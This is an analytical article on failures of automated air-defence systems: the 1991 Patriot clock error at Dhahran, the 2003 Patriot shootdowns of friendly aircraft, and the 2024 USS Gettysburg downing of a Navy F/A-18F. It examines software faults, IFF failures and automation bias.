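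| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of range gate (metres) | Shift as share of gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 (target lost) | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 | 180% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

Patriot officials told GAO that the system would not track a Scud once the range gate had shifted by 50%. A shift of that size moves a target from the middle of the gate to its edge. Alpha Battery had been running for over 100 hours, so its gate had shifted by about five times that amount.

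The distances in the table correspond to a Scud speed of about 2,000 metres per second. GAO's text gives the speed as 3,750 miles per hour, or about 1,680 metres per second, which would make the shift after 100 hours about 575 metres. The higher speed is plausible because *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) gives 2,000 metres per second as characteristic of these Scuds at a height of 10 to 12 kilometres. At either speed, the Scud was well outside the gate.

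### Why the running time mattered

Oddly, the error depended on how long the battery had been running. A computer uses the time since the last radar echo to predict where a missile will be, and that interval does not depend on when the crew switched the system on. If two echo times are both too small by one part in a million, so is the interval between them. For echoes a second apart, that would misplace a Scud by about two millimetres.

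Skeel's explanation is that the program converted the two times differently. During the Gulf conflict, programmers modified the software several times to cope with fast ballistic missiles. At least one modification added a more accurate routine for converting clock time. The program needed this routine in about half a dozen places, but the programmers left it out of some. So the computer sometimes subtracted a crudely converted time from an accurately converted one.

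Let m be the clock count at the earlier echo and n the count at the later one, and let ε be 2^−20. With the crude conversion for both, the calculated interval is

0.1(1 − ε)(n − m)

which is almost exactly right. With the accurate conversion for the later echo only, it is

0.1n − 0.1(1 − ε)m = 0.1(n − m) + 0.1εm

The extra term, 0.1εm, grows with the time since start-up, and after 100 hours it reaches 0.34 seconds. The computer therefore overestimates how far the Scud has travelled and sets the gate too far along its path.

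Skeel attributes this account only to "further inquiries", and GAO's report mentions no partial update. But GAO found that the shift was proportional to both the target's speed and the running time. Mismatched conversions would produce that pattern and a single crude conversion used throughout would not, so Skeel's account, or something close to it, is probably right. If so, an attempt to make the program more accurate introduced the failure, and the older, cruder code would not have lost the Scud in this way. Wallach warns that any bug fix can change a program's behaviour, and this would be an example.

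The design left two openings for the error. Ladkin (2015), in *Causal Analysis of the 1991 Patriot Missile System Failure*, argues that closing either would have been enough. If the program had measured time from a recent event, such as the start of the current radar scan, the poor conversion would have done no harm. If it had represented time properly, counting from start-up would have done no harm either. (Ladkin wrongly supposes that the battery fired an interceptor and misaimed it, but the argument does not depend on this.)

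### A design for short stays and slower targets

Patriot's designers built it to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2, or 1,500 miles per hour. They expected each battery to operate for only a few hours in one place and then move to avoid detection. The Gulf War was the first time Patriot was used against Scuds, which flew at about Mach 5. Batteries in Saudi Arabia and Israel stayed in permanent positions to guard cities and bases.

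The effects of the faster target and the longer running time multiplied. If a battery with the mismatched conversions had run for four hours and then tracked an aircraft at Mach 2, its gate would have been off by about nine metres, which is unlikely to have mattered. At Dhahran the target was about three times as fast and the running time 25 times as long, so the shift was about 75 times as large.

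To reveal the problem, a test had to run the computer for most of a day before the first target appeared. An exercise on a freshly started computer would have missed it, however many Scuds it simulated. After the failure, the Army ran this kind of endurance test to check that long running times caused no other trouble.

### What the Army knew, and when

| Date in February 1991 | Event |
|---|---|
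| 11 | The Patriot Project Office, which maintained the software, receives Israeli data showing a 20% shift after eight hours |
| 16 | The office releases corrected software |
| 21 | The office warns users that "very long run times" can shift the range gate |
| 24 | Tapes with the correction arrive in Saudi Arabia |
| 25 | The Scud hits the barracks |
| 26 | The correction reaches Dhahran |

Most of these dates come from GAO. The 24 February arrival date comes from an Associated Press report on internal Army papers, published in The Seattle Times. Army officials told GAO that arranging air and ground transport in wartime caused the delay. Saǧlam adds that the tapes did not have the highest delivery priority.

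The Israelis noticed the shift because they had attached data recorders to their batteries. Patriot had no built-in recorder, and American commanders decided not to use portable ones for fear that they might shut the system down unexpectedly.

The Israeli data were enough to calculate when a battery would stop tracking Scuds. The shift grew in proportion to time, so if it reached 20% in eight hours, it would reach 50% in 20 hours. GAO found that Army officials never used the data for this. They thought the Israeli experience was atypical and assumed other users did not run their systems for eight hours or more at a time. Their message of 21 February did not define "very long" because they presumed nobody would run a battery long enough for it to fail.

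The Seattle Times reported that operators received no alert because technicians considered the problem minor. GAO's later account of the message is more specific and probably more reliable. In either case, crews were not told how many hours the system could run before it needed a reboot.

Restarting the computer set the clock back to zero and took 60 to 90 seconds. A crew that restarted every eight hours would have lost at most four and a half minutes of operating time a day and kept the shift to 20% or less. According to The Seattle Times, most crews shut their computers off briefly after several hours, though they did not know this affected tracking.

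A 100-hour run ending at 8:32 pm on 25 February must have begun on the afternoon of 21 February, the day of the warning. By GAO's figures, Alpha Battery would have lost the ability to track Scuds around midday on 22 February, more than three days before the attack. Nothing in those three days made this obvious. The Department of Defense lists only two other Scuds fired at Dhahran in that time, both early on 23 February. One was not on a threatening course and the other broke up in flight.

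*Machine Failing* (2024) uses Dhahran to argue against the idea that accidents are inevitable in complex and tightly linked systems, because specialists understood this fault and had already written a correction. It blames a disconnect between the soldiers who used Patriot and the contractors who developed its software, which fits the mistaken guess about running times. But it goes too far in saying that improving the Army's own organisation could not have prevented the failure. The Patriot Project Office could have put "restart every eight hours" in its message without any change to the software.

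This fault was more predictable than a dud shell, since the Patriot officials had enough data to work out which batteries would fail and when they would start to fail. An average failure rate would not have shown this, because the fault would almost never affect a battery that restarted often but would always affect one that ran for four days. Nobody could have calculated whether a Scud would arrive while a battery was in that state, or where it would land. The Scud at Dhahran landed about two miles from the air base.

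Every battery running the uncorrected software had the same fault, so it could have caused a common-cause failure. But each battery's error depended on how long it had been running since its last restart. If neighbouring batteries had restarted at different times, at least one would always have had a small error. A second working battery would have helped at Dhahran only if its crew had restarted it recently enough.

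Some doubt about the cause remains because Alpha Battery recorded no data. Early official explanations blamed the Scud's break-up, and one senior officer said it had tumbled and so fell outside the limits for engaging it. By May 1991, Army investigators blamed a computer failure, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. The Army papers called the software error the most likely explanation but said the exact reason would never be known for sure. GAO's check of the program makes the software explanation much stronger than the early ones, because it shows that a battery running for that long would have lost even a Scud that was flying normally.

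### Whether a working battery would have stopped the Scud

Even with an accurate clock, the battery might not have saved the soldiers. It would have tracked the Scud and presumably fired, but Patriot had a poor record of destroying Scud warheads, and its failure rate is still disputed.

Official estimates of the share of Scuds that Patriot destroyed fell from 100% during the war to 52% by 1992, according to the House Committee on Government Operations. Sullivan and colleagues give the final figure as 59%. The Army had high confidence that Patriot had destroyed the warhead in only about 25% of engagements. GAO found strong evidence of this, such as disabled Scuds with Patriot fragments in them, in about 9% of engagements. The Army collected too little data to estimate the true success rate, so the 9% figure is not an estimate of it.

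Patriot's computer did not reliably record whether an interceptor had destroyed its target. It recorded a probable kill when an interceptor exploded near the calculated point, even if the explosion was up to six times too far away to be effective. Hildreth (1992), in *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness*, found printouts of radar tracking data for only about a fifth of the warhead kills that the Army claimed. Operators had to press a button to make each printout, often while under attack.

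Theodore Postol and George Lewis of MIT studied television footage and concluded that nearly all of the interceptors they could see had missed, often by hundreds of metres. Peter Zimmerman objected that the cameras took only 30 frames a second, and a Scud moves so far between frames that a well-timed explosion can appear to be behind it. Sullivan and colleagues, a panel of physicists, agreed that video cannot give an exact miss distance but found the objection inadequate. An interceptor had to explode within 5 to 10 metres of the warhead to destroy it. Postol and Lewis counted a clear miss only if the gap was at least three times the distance the Scud moved between frames. For a Scud seen from the side at 2,000 metres per second, that is about 200 metres, of which the frame rate could explain only about 70.

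*Response to Science & Global Security Article*, a reply to the panel, argued that the video criteria made a finding of failure almost certain. Other defenders of Patriot cited the limited damage on the ground. Charles Zraket, a former president of the research company MITRE, told Congress that dozens of Scuds had fallen in inhabited areas without the devastation that their warheads should have caused. But some Scuds that no Patriot had engaged also landed as duds or burned only partially, so the limited damage is weak evidence of interception.

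The clock error is very likely why Alpha Battery did not fire, but the soldiers may well have died even if it had. The Scud that hit the barracks had broken up as it fell, which made its warhead harder to identify and hit. If the Army's high-confidence figure is about right, a working battery had roughly one chance in four of destroying it. Counting only the cases with strong evidence suggests a chance nearer one in eleven. The Army's broader estimate of Patriot's success rate in Saudi Arabia was 70%, but that included Scuds that Patriot had hit without necessarily destroying them.

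## Iraq, 2003: Patriot batteries fire on friendly aircraft

Twelve years after Dhahran, Patriot batteries again defended against Iraqi missiles, with new software and a new type of interceptor. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas the batteries protected. The batteries engaged all nine, and the panel judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. But Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen, and a friendly pilot attacked another battery after its radar locked on to the pilot's aircraft.

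| Local date, 2003 | Aircraft | What the software took it for | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 March | British Tornado ZG710 | Anti-radiation missile | Patriot destroys the aircraft, killing the pilot and navigator |
| 25 March | US Air Force F-16 | Unclear | F-16 pilot fires at the battery and disables its radar; nobody is hurt |
| 2 April | US Navy F/A-18C | Ballistic missile | Patriot destroys the aircraft, killing the pilot |

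The Ministry of Defence's summary of the British board of inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), gives the time of the first shootdown as 23:48 on 22 March, which was 02:48 on 23 March in Kuwait. Scharre and some press reports wrongly give the date as 24 March.

The F-16 case is the least documented. The news agency UPI (2003) cites a Washington Post report that the battery's crew had taken cover from artillery fire, which left the Patriot in automatic mode. According to the Defense Science Board, the pilot believed the battery belonged to the enemy. The Patriot launched nothing, so the only false engagement that day was the pilot's attack on the battery.

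### A descending aircraft that fitted the rules for a missile

An anti-radiation missile steers towards radar emissions, so a Patriot battery's radar makes it a natural target. On the night of the Tornado shootdown, the battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their computer compared each track with stored criteria for different threats, which included the object's flight profile and whether it answered a radio query about its identity.

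The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from a mission over Iraq. It was at about 18,000 feet and had just begun descending to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. Its descent met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and it did not answer the identification query. The Patriot crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them, had about a minute to decide, and fired. FlightGlobal gives the range as 25 kilometres.

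The board's summary gives no speeds or angles, but the board called the criteria "very broad" because they reflected the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. They were so broad that they also covered a fighter-bomber coming in to land. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Tighter criteria would have raised the risk of missing an unfamiliar missile but removed a hazard that recurred with routine flights. The Tornado was following the published speeds and heights for a return to the base, but those procedures did not account for the positions of the Patriot batteries.

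The program applied its rules correctly, but the rules were unsuited to the place where it was used. Nothing in the British findings suggests a miscalculation like the clock error of 1991. This kind of error is repeatable, because any aircraft that made the same descent and failed to answer the query would probably have been classified as the same missile. The other Tornado was unharmed, presumably because the battery received its reply.

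### The missing reply and the missing links

The radio query is part of a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). A battery sends a coded signal, and equipment on a friendly aircraft replies automatically. A valid reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because neither a missile nor a friendly aircraft with broken equipment will reply.

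The Ministry of Defence summary concludes that the Tornado's IFF had a fault that the crew did not know about. Ground staff had tested the encrypted mode, Mode 4, before the engines started, and it worked. But the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a type of power failure that might not trigger a cockpit warning. The air force had procedures for aircraft without IFF, but a crew could follow them only if they knew their IFF had failed.

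Coalition aircraft also used unencrypted Mode 1 codes, but the battery had not loaded them. The board counted this as a contributory factor, but loading the codes would have made no difference if the Tornado's equipment had lost power completely.

The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States. Its crew could reach their battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery, and they had no data link showing the wider air traffic. The board thought a fuller picture would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as friendly. It lists "autonomous operation" among the causes, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that the weapon fired without a person. The Defense Science Board found similar gaps across the whole air-defence network. Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and warships could not reliably share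 their tracks or match tracks of the same object.

American and British investigators emphasized different causes. US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the failed IFF and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board cited the IFF failure along with the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the crew's training and the planning of air routes. The British account is more useful for prediction because some IFF sets were bound to fail over tens of thousands of flights, and the broad criteria meant that the system could classify an aircraft with a failed set as an attacking missile.

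### A missile track with no missile

In automatic mode, Patriot fires unless an operator stops it, and operators have few points at which to influence a decision. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that the logic of this mode came from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among aircraft. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s.

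Scharre reports that the battery that hit the Tornado was in semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each shot. A person therefore approved the shot after the system had misidentified the aircraft. Hawley and Scharre report that the battery that hit the F/A-18 was in automatic mode, so it was operating as a supervised autonomous weapon.

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders put the launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready, a step meant to allow a second check of the target. A British commander assured aircrews there was "no danger of inadvertent engagement", according to UPI.

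Just after midnight on 2 April, a battery near Karbala displayed an incoming ballistic missile. Riggs, a television reporter who had been embedded with the battery's battalion, describes the incident from Army sources in *Blue On Blue* (2004). The track was convincing, with a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact point on the battery itself. Other batteries appeared to be tracking the same object, and the battalion's control centre confirmed it.

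The officer directing the battle at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". In Hawley's account, the officer only wanted to prepare, and did not know or had forgotten that a ready launcher in automatic mode would fire by itself. The launchers fired two interceptors before the crew could call up the data that would have shown whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft.

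Other accounts give the operators a more active role. Brookings cites a CNA study in which the operator approved the system's recommendation to fire "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that Central Command blamed operators at two batteries. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that soldiers had violated launch procedures, but that the published summary did not explain why the batteries had misidentified the jet. Hawley's account is the most detailed, and the approval CNA describes may be the order Hawley reports. The evidence may never settle the matter, because none of the battalion's electronic data recorders was working, according to Riggs. A lack of recordings had also hampered the Dhahran inquiry.

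### How two radars can produce a false missile

Hawley and Scharre both attribute the false track to electromagnetic interference. Postol, one of the MIT researchers who had disputed Patriot's success in 1991, proposes a mechanism in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*. He inferred it as an outsider.

A radar measures distance by timing. It sends out a pulse, waits for the echo, and multiplies half the waiting time by the speed of light, c. Suppose that two similar radars, A and B, are tracking the same aircraft in the same operating mode. B sends its pulse a short time Δt after A does. B's pulse bounces off the aircraft and reaches A after travelling a total distance d. If A's computer mistakes this for the echo of its own pulse, it calculates

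apparent distance = (cΔt + d) / 2

A delay of one ten-thousandth of a second adds 15 kilometres to the apparent distance. Because A's antenna is pointing at the aircraft, the false object, or "ghost", appears in the right direction but at the wrong distance, and therefore at the wrong height. If the delay changes, the ghost moves relative to the aircraft. If the delay shrank by ten millionths of a second every second, the ghost would approach 1,500 metres per second faster than the aircraft, a speed that ballistic missiles reach but fighters do not.

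Some of what the crews saw fits this explanation and suggests that the aircraft themselves were causing the false missile tracks. Riggs reports that a battery about 100 miles farther south was watching the other F/A-18 in the flight when the aircraft's symbol changed from an unknown object to a ballistic missile. The next day the Karbala battery displayed 15 missiles at once, which Army sources believed were friendly aircraft.

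The explanation would also make the hit less of a coincidence. Hawley suggests that the interceptor reached the area, switched on its seeker to look for a missile that did not exist, and detected the F/A-18, which was "simply in the wrong place at the wrong time". But if the ghost lay in the aircraft's direction, an interceptor heading for the ghost would probably have had the aircraft somewhere in front of it.

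Agreement between batteries would normally be good evidence that a target is real. It is much weaker evidence if the batteries' closeness to one another causes false tracks, because several batteries could then display one for the same reason. This form of common-cause failure weakened the check on which the crew relied. John Pike, a defence analyst, told MIT Technology Review that the Army had not foreseen such conflicts between batteries and had used Patriot in ways it had not practised in peacetime.

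Interference explains only one of the two shootdowns. *Machine Failing*, Jeffrey Ding's study of military software, notes that ghost tracks played no part in the Tornado case.

### Why the crews believed the display

Automation bias is undue trust in a machine's output. Scharre reports that an Army investigation criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question", and the British board found that crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats and did not concentrate on those specific to Iraq or on how to recognise a false alarm.

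Hawley traces this trust to the 1991 war, after which the Army was so pleased with Patriot that it came to rely on the automatic mode. It then reduced its crews' training and level of experience. The remaining training was largely rote drills to certify soldiers for duty. Hawley argues that a crew that has only practised set procedures copes as badly with an unusual situation as the software does, and that a poorly trained crew makes an automated system "a de facto fully automated system" even if the rules require human approval. *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), an internal paper from the Army's air defence school, found that soldiers knew little about the settings loaded into Patriot at start-up, where they came from or how they affected the battle.

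The job would have been hard even for well-trained operators. A Patriot operator may watch a screen all day while nothing happens and then have a minute to overrule the computer. Hawley thinks people are very poor at this kind of monitoring and that it is often unreasonable to expect it of them. Ding goes further, arguing in *Machine Failing* that even experienced operators had too little time and information to reduce the risk much.

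That is probably too pessimistic, since two crews did not act on what their displays showed. The officers who saw the second F/A-18 change to a missile on their display had orders to launch, but they waited and examined the flight data. The crew whose display showed 15 missiles had authority to shoot but did not, because by then they distrusted the system. Riggs notes that the first crew had more time because its battery was further to the rear.

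In a 1995 simulation study described by UPI, friendly aircraft that strayed from their expected paths within range of a Patriot did so for 30 to 79 seconds, while hostile aircraft stayed off those paths for at least 90. Waiting 60 seconds before firing reduced the number of friendly aircraft shot down by 86% without letting any more enemy aircraft through. The wait reduced one type of error without increasing the other because it gave crews more information. Waiting is harder when the target appears to be a missile. The crew that shot down the Tornado had only about a minute, although the British board thought that even a delay would probably have led the computer to reclassify the aircraft as its flight path changed.

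### Two engagements out of eleven

Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18% of their engagements (2 of 11) were against friendly aircraft. *Machine Failing* gives 25% (3 of 12) by including the F-16. The lower figure is the better measure of false engagements, because no Patriot fired at the F-16.

The error was extremely rare relative to the number of friendly flights. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriots shot down roughly one aircraft for every 20,000. The Defense Science Board pointed out that the 60 Patriot fire units in the field had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. Even one error per million observations could therefore cause a shootdown.

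The two figures differ so much because of the base rate. Friendly aircraft flew more than 4,000 sorties for each missile that Patriot engaged. At that ratio, keeping friendly aircraft down to 1% of engagements would have required an error rate of about one in 450,000 sorties. If Iraq had instead fired 900 missiles and the batteries had engaged them all, the same two shootdowns would have killed the same three airmen but made up only 0.2% of engagements. The share of engagements therefore helps a crew judge how far to trust an alarm, but the danger to a pilot depends on the rate per sortie.

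Neither figure would have supported a precise forecast. Even if shootdowns occurred independently, two in 41,000 sorties would be consistent with a true rate anywhere between about one in 6,000 and one in 170,000. The shootdowns may not have been independent, since interference could affect several aircraft on the same night.

No Iraqi aircraft took off during the war, and Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, asked UPI why Patriots were targeting aircraft at all. The crews thought they were targeting missiles, because both aircraft had appeared on their screens as missiles. An order not to fire on aircraft would therefore not have saved either one.

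### Warnings before the war

The Army had plenty of evidence that Patriot could attack friendly aircraft. UPI, citing a master's thesis by retired Marine major Jeffrey Chlebowski, reports that in the 1988 Green Flag exercise, Patriot crews "fired on" half of the friendly aircraft that strayed into missile zones while jamming blocked IFF and radio. With IFF restored, the share fell to 6%. The National Research Council said a test in August 1993 again produced unacceptably high levels of simulated friendly fire. Coyle told Government Executive (*Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, 2003) that fixing the identification problems "clearly was not a priority". The Defense Science Board noted that IFF had performed poorly in many exercises and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

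Operational tests had already revealed the error that killed the Tornado's crew. According to Scharre, quoted in *Machine Failing*, the tests showed that Patriot might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army neither corrected the problem nor included it in operators' training.

The ghost tracks were a newer problem, and soldiers told Riggs they had never seen anything like them before operating in Kuwait in the weeks before the invasion. Once, an employee of Raytheon, the manufacturer, burst into the operations centre there shouting "Don't shoot!", and soldiers said afterwards that they had nearly brought down a Navy F/A-18. An officer sent daily reports on the false tracks to higher command, but Raytheon's trainer could not make the system reproduce them, so crews could not practise telling them from real missiles. *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004) reports hundreds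 of them before and during the invasion, and adds that crews had only faulty mobile phones for checking them with other batteries.

A Patriot battery in Jordan had also displayed false missiles before the war, but the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait never heard about it. An internal Army report that Riggs cites concluded that sharing this experience could have minimised the problem. The air defence school's paper also found that crews in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Jordan had not exchanged information about anomalies.

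In a 1992 paper, Hawley had warned the Army against relying on the automatic mode. After the shootdowns, a technical specialist on the investigating team read it and said it had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot". Hawley makes the narrower claim that human factors specialists are very good at predicting which kinds of error will occur, but very weak at predicting when and how many. The prewar exercises support this. They had revealed that aircraft without working IFF were in danger, but a rate for aircraft that had strayed into missile zones under jamming could not be converted into a rate for 41,000 wartime sorties. The exercises also did not indicate that a particular jet would be shot down near Karbala.

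### What changed afterwards

As a first remedy after the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from engaging anything without its permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a unit to get permission, so the rule in effect removed Patriot from the war. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

Later changes addressed the causes more directly. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists satellite radios to connect battalions with higher headquarters, and software to better identify and classify aircraft and match tracks. The commander who reviewed the British inquiry recommended an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

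Scharre wrote in 2016 that the Army had corrected the problems in both the system and its training. Hawley disagreed a year later, writing that crews now practised incidents like those of 2003 and learned to question the computer's classifications, but that their training was not much longer and soldiers still moved on before they became proficient. Similar errors still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when events did not follow the test script. Hawley's assessment is probably more reliable, because Hawley was closer to the training and the tests.

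Both Hawley and Ding also blame the way the Pentagon buys software. Developers settle the requirements at the start, and soldiers try the result only when it is almost finished and too expensive to redesign. Operators could have discovered much earlier that the missile criteria were too broad if they had tried them against ordinary air traffic. Such tests might not have revealed the ghosts, which seem to have appeared only when several batteries close together tracked the same aircraft.

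A later Army manual, which Brookings quotes, requires crews to engage aircraft only in manual mode, to reduce the risk of friendly fire. Against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, crews may use either mode and typically choose automatic. In 2003 the computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, so the manual-only rule would not have protected either aircraft.

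## The Red Sea, 2024: a cruiser's crew acts on false identifications

On 22 December 2024, the crew of the American cruiser USS Gettysburg decided to fire on two American fighters over the Red Sea. Because people made the decision, the ship was not operating as an autonomous weapon. As with the Tornado in 2003, people approved the shots after their equipment had failed to show that the aircraft were friendly. Human approval did not stop an error that had begun earlier, in the software, partly because the crew did not know that their identification data was unreliable.

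The Gettysburg belonged to the strike group of the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, which was fighting the Houthis, an Iran-backed movement in Yemen that had been attacking shipping. The cruiser's crew mistook two F/A-18F Super Hornets for anti-ship cruise missiles as the jets were returning to the carrier. They shot down the first, whose two airmen ejected safely, and narrowly missed the second. They also targeted a third jet but did not fire. The Navy released a redacted 152-page investigation of the incident in December 2025, according to Air Force Times.

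Accounts of the near miss differ. Associated Press' *Takeaways from the Navy's investigations into 4 mishaps during Houthi campaign* reports that the ship stopped its second missile shortly before impact. But according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the jet's crew saw the missile's motor burn out and felt the turbulence as it passed one or two plane lengths behind them. The airmen had the better view, so their account is probably right.

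### How the jets lost their friendly label

The Gettysburg's combat system, Aegis, links its radar, computers and missiles. Aegis can identify a friendly aircraft in several ways. The ship can send an IFF query in Mode 5, which is encrypted. The aircraft can also report its position and identity over Link 16, a data network that ships and aircraft share. A third system, Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), pools tracking data from several ships and aircraft.

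Each report helps only if the computer attaches it to the right track. Sailors on the Gettysburg told investigators that IFF failed intermittently. Some replies were out of date, some Mode 5 replies did not appear on the display, and some IFF data did not match the CEC tracks.

A single fault in the exchange of data, such as a late reply, can cause both type I and type II errors. *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026), an analysis by an Indian Air Force officer, puts the first jet's speed at 300 knots and the second jet five nautical miles behind it. At that speed, an aircraft covers five nautical miles in a minute. If a reply from the first jet had reached the display a minute late, it would have appeared roughly where the second jet was, and the first would have had no reply beside it. If a missile had been following instead of a jet, the same delay could have made the missile look friendly.

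Several other sources of information failed or weakened the same night:

| Source | What it normally provides | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | Coded replies from friendly aircraft | Replies came late, did not appear or did not match tracks |
| Link 16 | Aircraft's own reports of position and identity | Network was down for about three hours that evening, after repeated earlier losses |
| Ship's radar | Continuous tracks of nearby objects | Crew reduced its coverage while a helicopter landed |
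| E-2D early-warning aircraft | A view of the airspace from above | Its radar had a fault |

Link 16 came back a little after 9 pm GMT, more than two hours before the shots at about 11:25 pm, so the outage alone does not explain the mistake. Investigators also listed a problem with the Link 16 messages that carry an aircraft's position and identity.

Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, described a possible sequence of events in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. In his account, at least one operator received a valid IFF reply from the first jet. The ship then shut down a large part of its radar to protect the approaching helicopter. When the radar detected the jet again, someone labelled it a "vampire", the Navy's term for an incoming hostile missile. A second operator had recognised the jet from its radar emissions, but reported this by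 pressing a button instead of speaking, and the message got stuck in the computer system.

This sequence would explain how a correct identification could be lost. If the radar stops updating a track, the next detection may start a new one without the old label. Eyer wrote before the Navy released its report and relied on unnamed sources, so his details are less certain than the investigators' findings. But TWZ's account of the report supports the timing, since the radar's coverage was reduced until shortly before the shots.

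### From "unknown" to "hostile"

The two jets appeared as "unknown" rather than "friendly", according to Air Force Times. That label was accurate because the system lacked the data to identify them. The crew then mistook them for cruise missiles.

The crew had some reason to act on the identifications. The strike group had just carried out its first attack on the Houthis and had spent several hours shooting down the drones and missiles that followed. Observers on the Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. Eyer adds that ships under attack must engage anything "not positively identified as friendly". Under this rule, missing data makes a false engagement more likely, whereas under a rule that required positive evidence of a threat, it would make a missed engagement more likely.

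How much a missing reply should worry a crew depends on how well the IFF works. Let m be the share of missiles among the objects approaching the ship, and suppose that the rest are friendly aircraft. Let u be the share of friendly aircraft whose replies fail to appear. Missiles never reply, so

share of silent objects that are missiles = m / (m + (1 − m)u)

To take invented numbers, suppose that 10% of the objects are missiles. If the IFF loses 1% of friendly replies, about 92% of the silent objects are missiles. If it loses 20%, about 36% are. A silent object looks the same on the screen in both cases, so a crew that wrongly believes its IFF is working will be far too confident that the object is a missile.

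Investigators wrote that the Gettysburg's crew had an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working properly. A new team had just come on watch and did not know about the IFF malfunction, according to The Washington Times (2025). Yet the watch officer's logbook showed an average of eleven Mode 5 failures a day in the preceding week, Shukla reports. In the last five hours there were five failures and resets, and the ship reported none of them to its superiors.

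The ship's missile system has an automatic safeguard that should have helped. According to Eyer, it sends an IFF query before any shot and will not fire at an aircraft that gives a valid Mode 5 reply. But the safeguard depends on the same replies as the display. This is a small example of common-cause failure, because an aircraft whose replies do not get through loses both its friendly label and its protection from being fired at.

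The Tornado's broken IFF endangered only the Tornado, but a fault in a ship's IFF, like the Gettysburg's, endangers every friendly aircraft that comes near. That may be why the Gettysburg's crew targeted three jets in quick succession.

### A software fault in other ships

The Gettysburg was the first cruiser of its class to complete a deep modernisation that included major upgrades to its air defences, according to TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*.

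A Navy officer told reporters that the fault in how IFF exchanged data with other systems was "not just a cruiser issue" but existed "across the board". Another said the Navy had spent over $55 million since the shootdown correcting deficiencies in Aegis. Officials described the fault only in general terms, so it is still unclear exactly which data went missing on the Gettysburg that night, and why.

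Eyer offers a more specific explanation, that Mode 5 replies, Link 16 identity reports and electronic warfare reports tended to get stuck in the part of Aegis that handles identification. Eyer also says that the Navy rushed this software to the ship with serious known faults and did not tell the crew about them. The officials' statements make the first claim more plausible, but they do not confirm that the Navy kept the faults from the crew. Business Insider reports that early in the deployment the Navy had identified "significant degradation" in the ship's core system for working with other units, including problems with identification and mutual tracking. Somebody therefore knew that the data was unreliable, although the team on watch may not have known.

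More than 30 American warships had taken part in the fighting, and the Houthis had tried to attack the Navy more than 200 times. If the fault was as widespread as the officer said, it must usually have done no harm. On the Gettysburg, it coincided with a change of watch and a helicopter landing, while the E-2D's radar was faulty and the crew expected no friendly aircraft.

Business Insider reports that a German warship mistakenly fired at an American Reaper drone earlier in the same campaign, in February 2024. The missiles did not reach the drone because of a technical malfunction in the ship's radar system. The same malfunction could have let a real attacker through.

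The official summary of causes, in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser (sailors speaking up firmly when they see a mistake) and a lack of cohesion in the strike group, but none of the technical problems. *Machine Failing* criticises the main theories of military accidents for looking only at how organisations use software and neglecting how they acquired and developed it. The summary is open to the same criticism, although officials did discuss the software with reporters.

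### What the crew and their commanders could have done

The human failures were still serious. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown with the strike group. The Navy had planned a ten-day group exercise before the deployment but cut it to two days because it was short of refuelling ships, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). The cruiser was in charge of the group's air defence but took no part in planning that night's strike. Shukla reports that its crew had a couple of printed slides from the briefing, but the slides did not include the plan for the defending fighters.

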